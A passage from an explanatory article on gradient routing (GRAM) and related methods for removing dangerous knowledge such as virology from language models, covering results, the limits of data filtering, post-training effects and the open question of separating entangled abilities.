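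After the researchers deleted all four modules, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This lower score is the best argument for gradient routing over filtering, the method it otherwise tries to imitate. GRAM was slightly worse on core data, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. To do well here, it needed modules an eighth of their previous size and a slightly smaller core.

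The labels were also missing at random, so every kind of virology paper still had labelled examples. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it might recognise journal articles but miss forum posts that describe the same techniques in slang. If no labelled text resembles those posts, the virology module may not predict them well enough to keep the core from learning them. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

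### What developers would still have to solve

Developers have to choose which subjects get modules before training starts. If they later discover that the model knows something dangerous about a subject without a module, they have nothing to delete. Ghosal and colleagues reduce this problem by making every article removable, but their method can't yet handle a removal request that cuts across the sources they defined.

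Neither method has been tested with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation. It could easily affect it, since Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons responsible for each subject changed most during the first round of such training. Until someone tests this, any mark of completion on a GRAM module is provisional. In July 2026, the researchers described the work as preliminary and said that Anthropic had not applied it to its production models.

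Nearly all the results also measure how well a model predicts text. This is usually a good guide to ability, but a few dangerous facts could survive the deletion without noticeably changing the average score. None of the models was large enough to attempt the tasks that worry developers.

### Whether entangled abilities can be separated

Some abilities share parameters only because training happened to mix them, and gradient routing can reduce this overlap. Others depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. Filtering out texts about weapons might therefore not be enough, and filtering out all of biology would make the model useless to biologists. They accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another, and claim only that gradient routing could reduce the harm.

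Some evidence supports that modest claim. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model predicted biology worse than either filtered model did, but it predicted the neighbouring subjects better than the strictly filtered one. Relearning biology took as much fine-tuning as it did for the strictly filtered model, and seven times as much as for a model that had unlearned biology after training. The method's drawback was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

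GRAM keeps the helpful and harmful parts of virology in the same module, so a laboratory given access for vaccine research also gets whatever would help it make a weapon. The module makes it easier to restrict access, but someone still has to decide which users to trust with it.

A user without access can also supply some of the missing knowledge by pasting specialist papers into the conversation. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is. Models with better general reasoning can do more with such papers, and developers won't want to delete that ability. Deletion should therefore work best for facts that appear only in specialist texts, and worst for skills such as planning an experiment, which the core also needs for harmless work.
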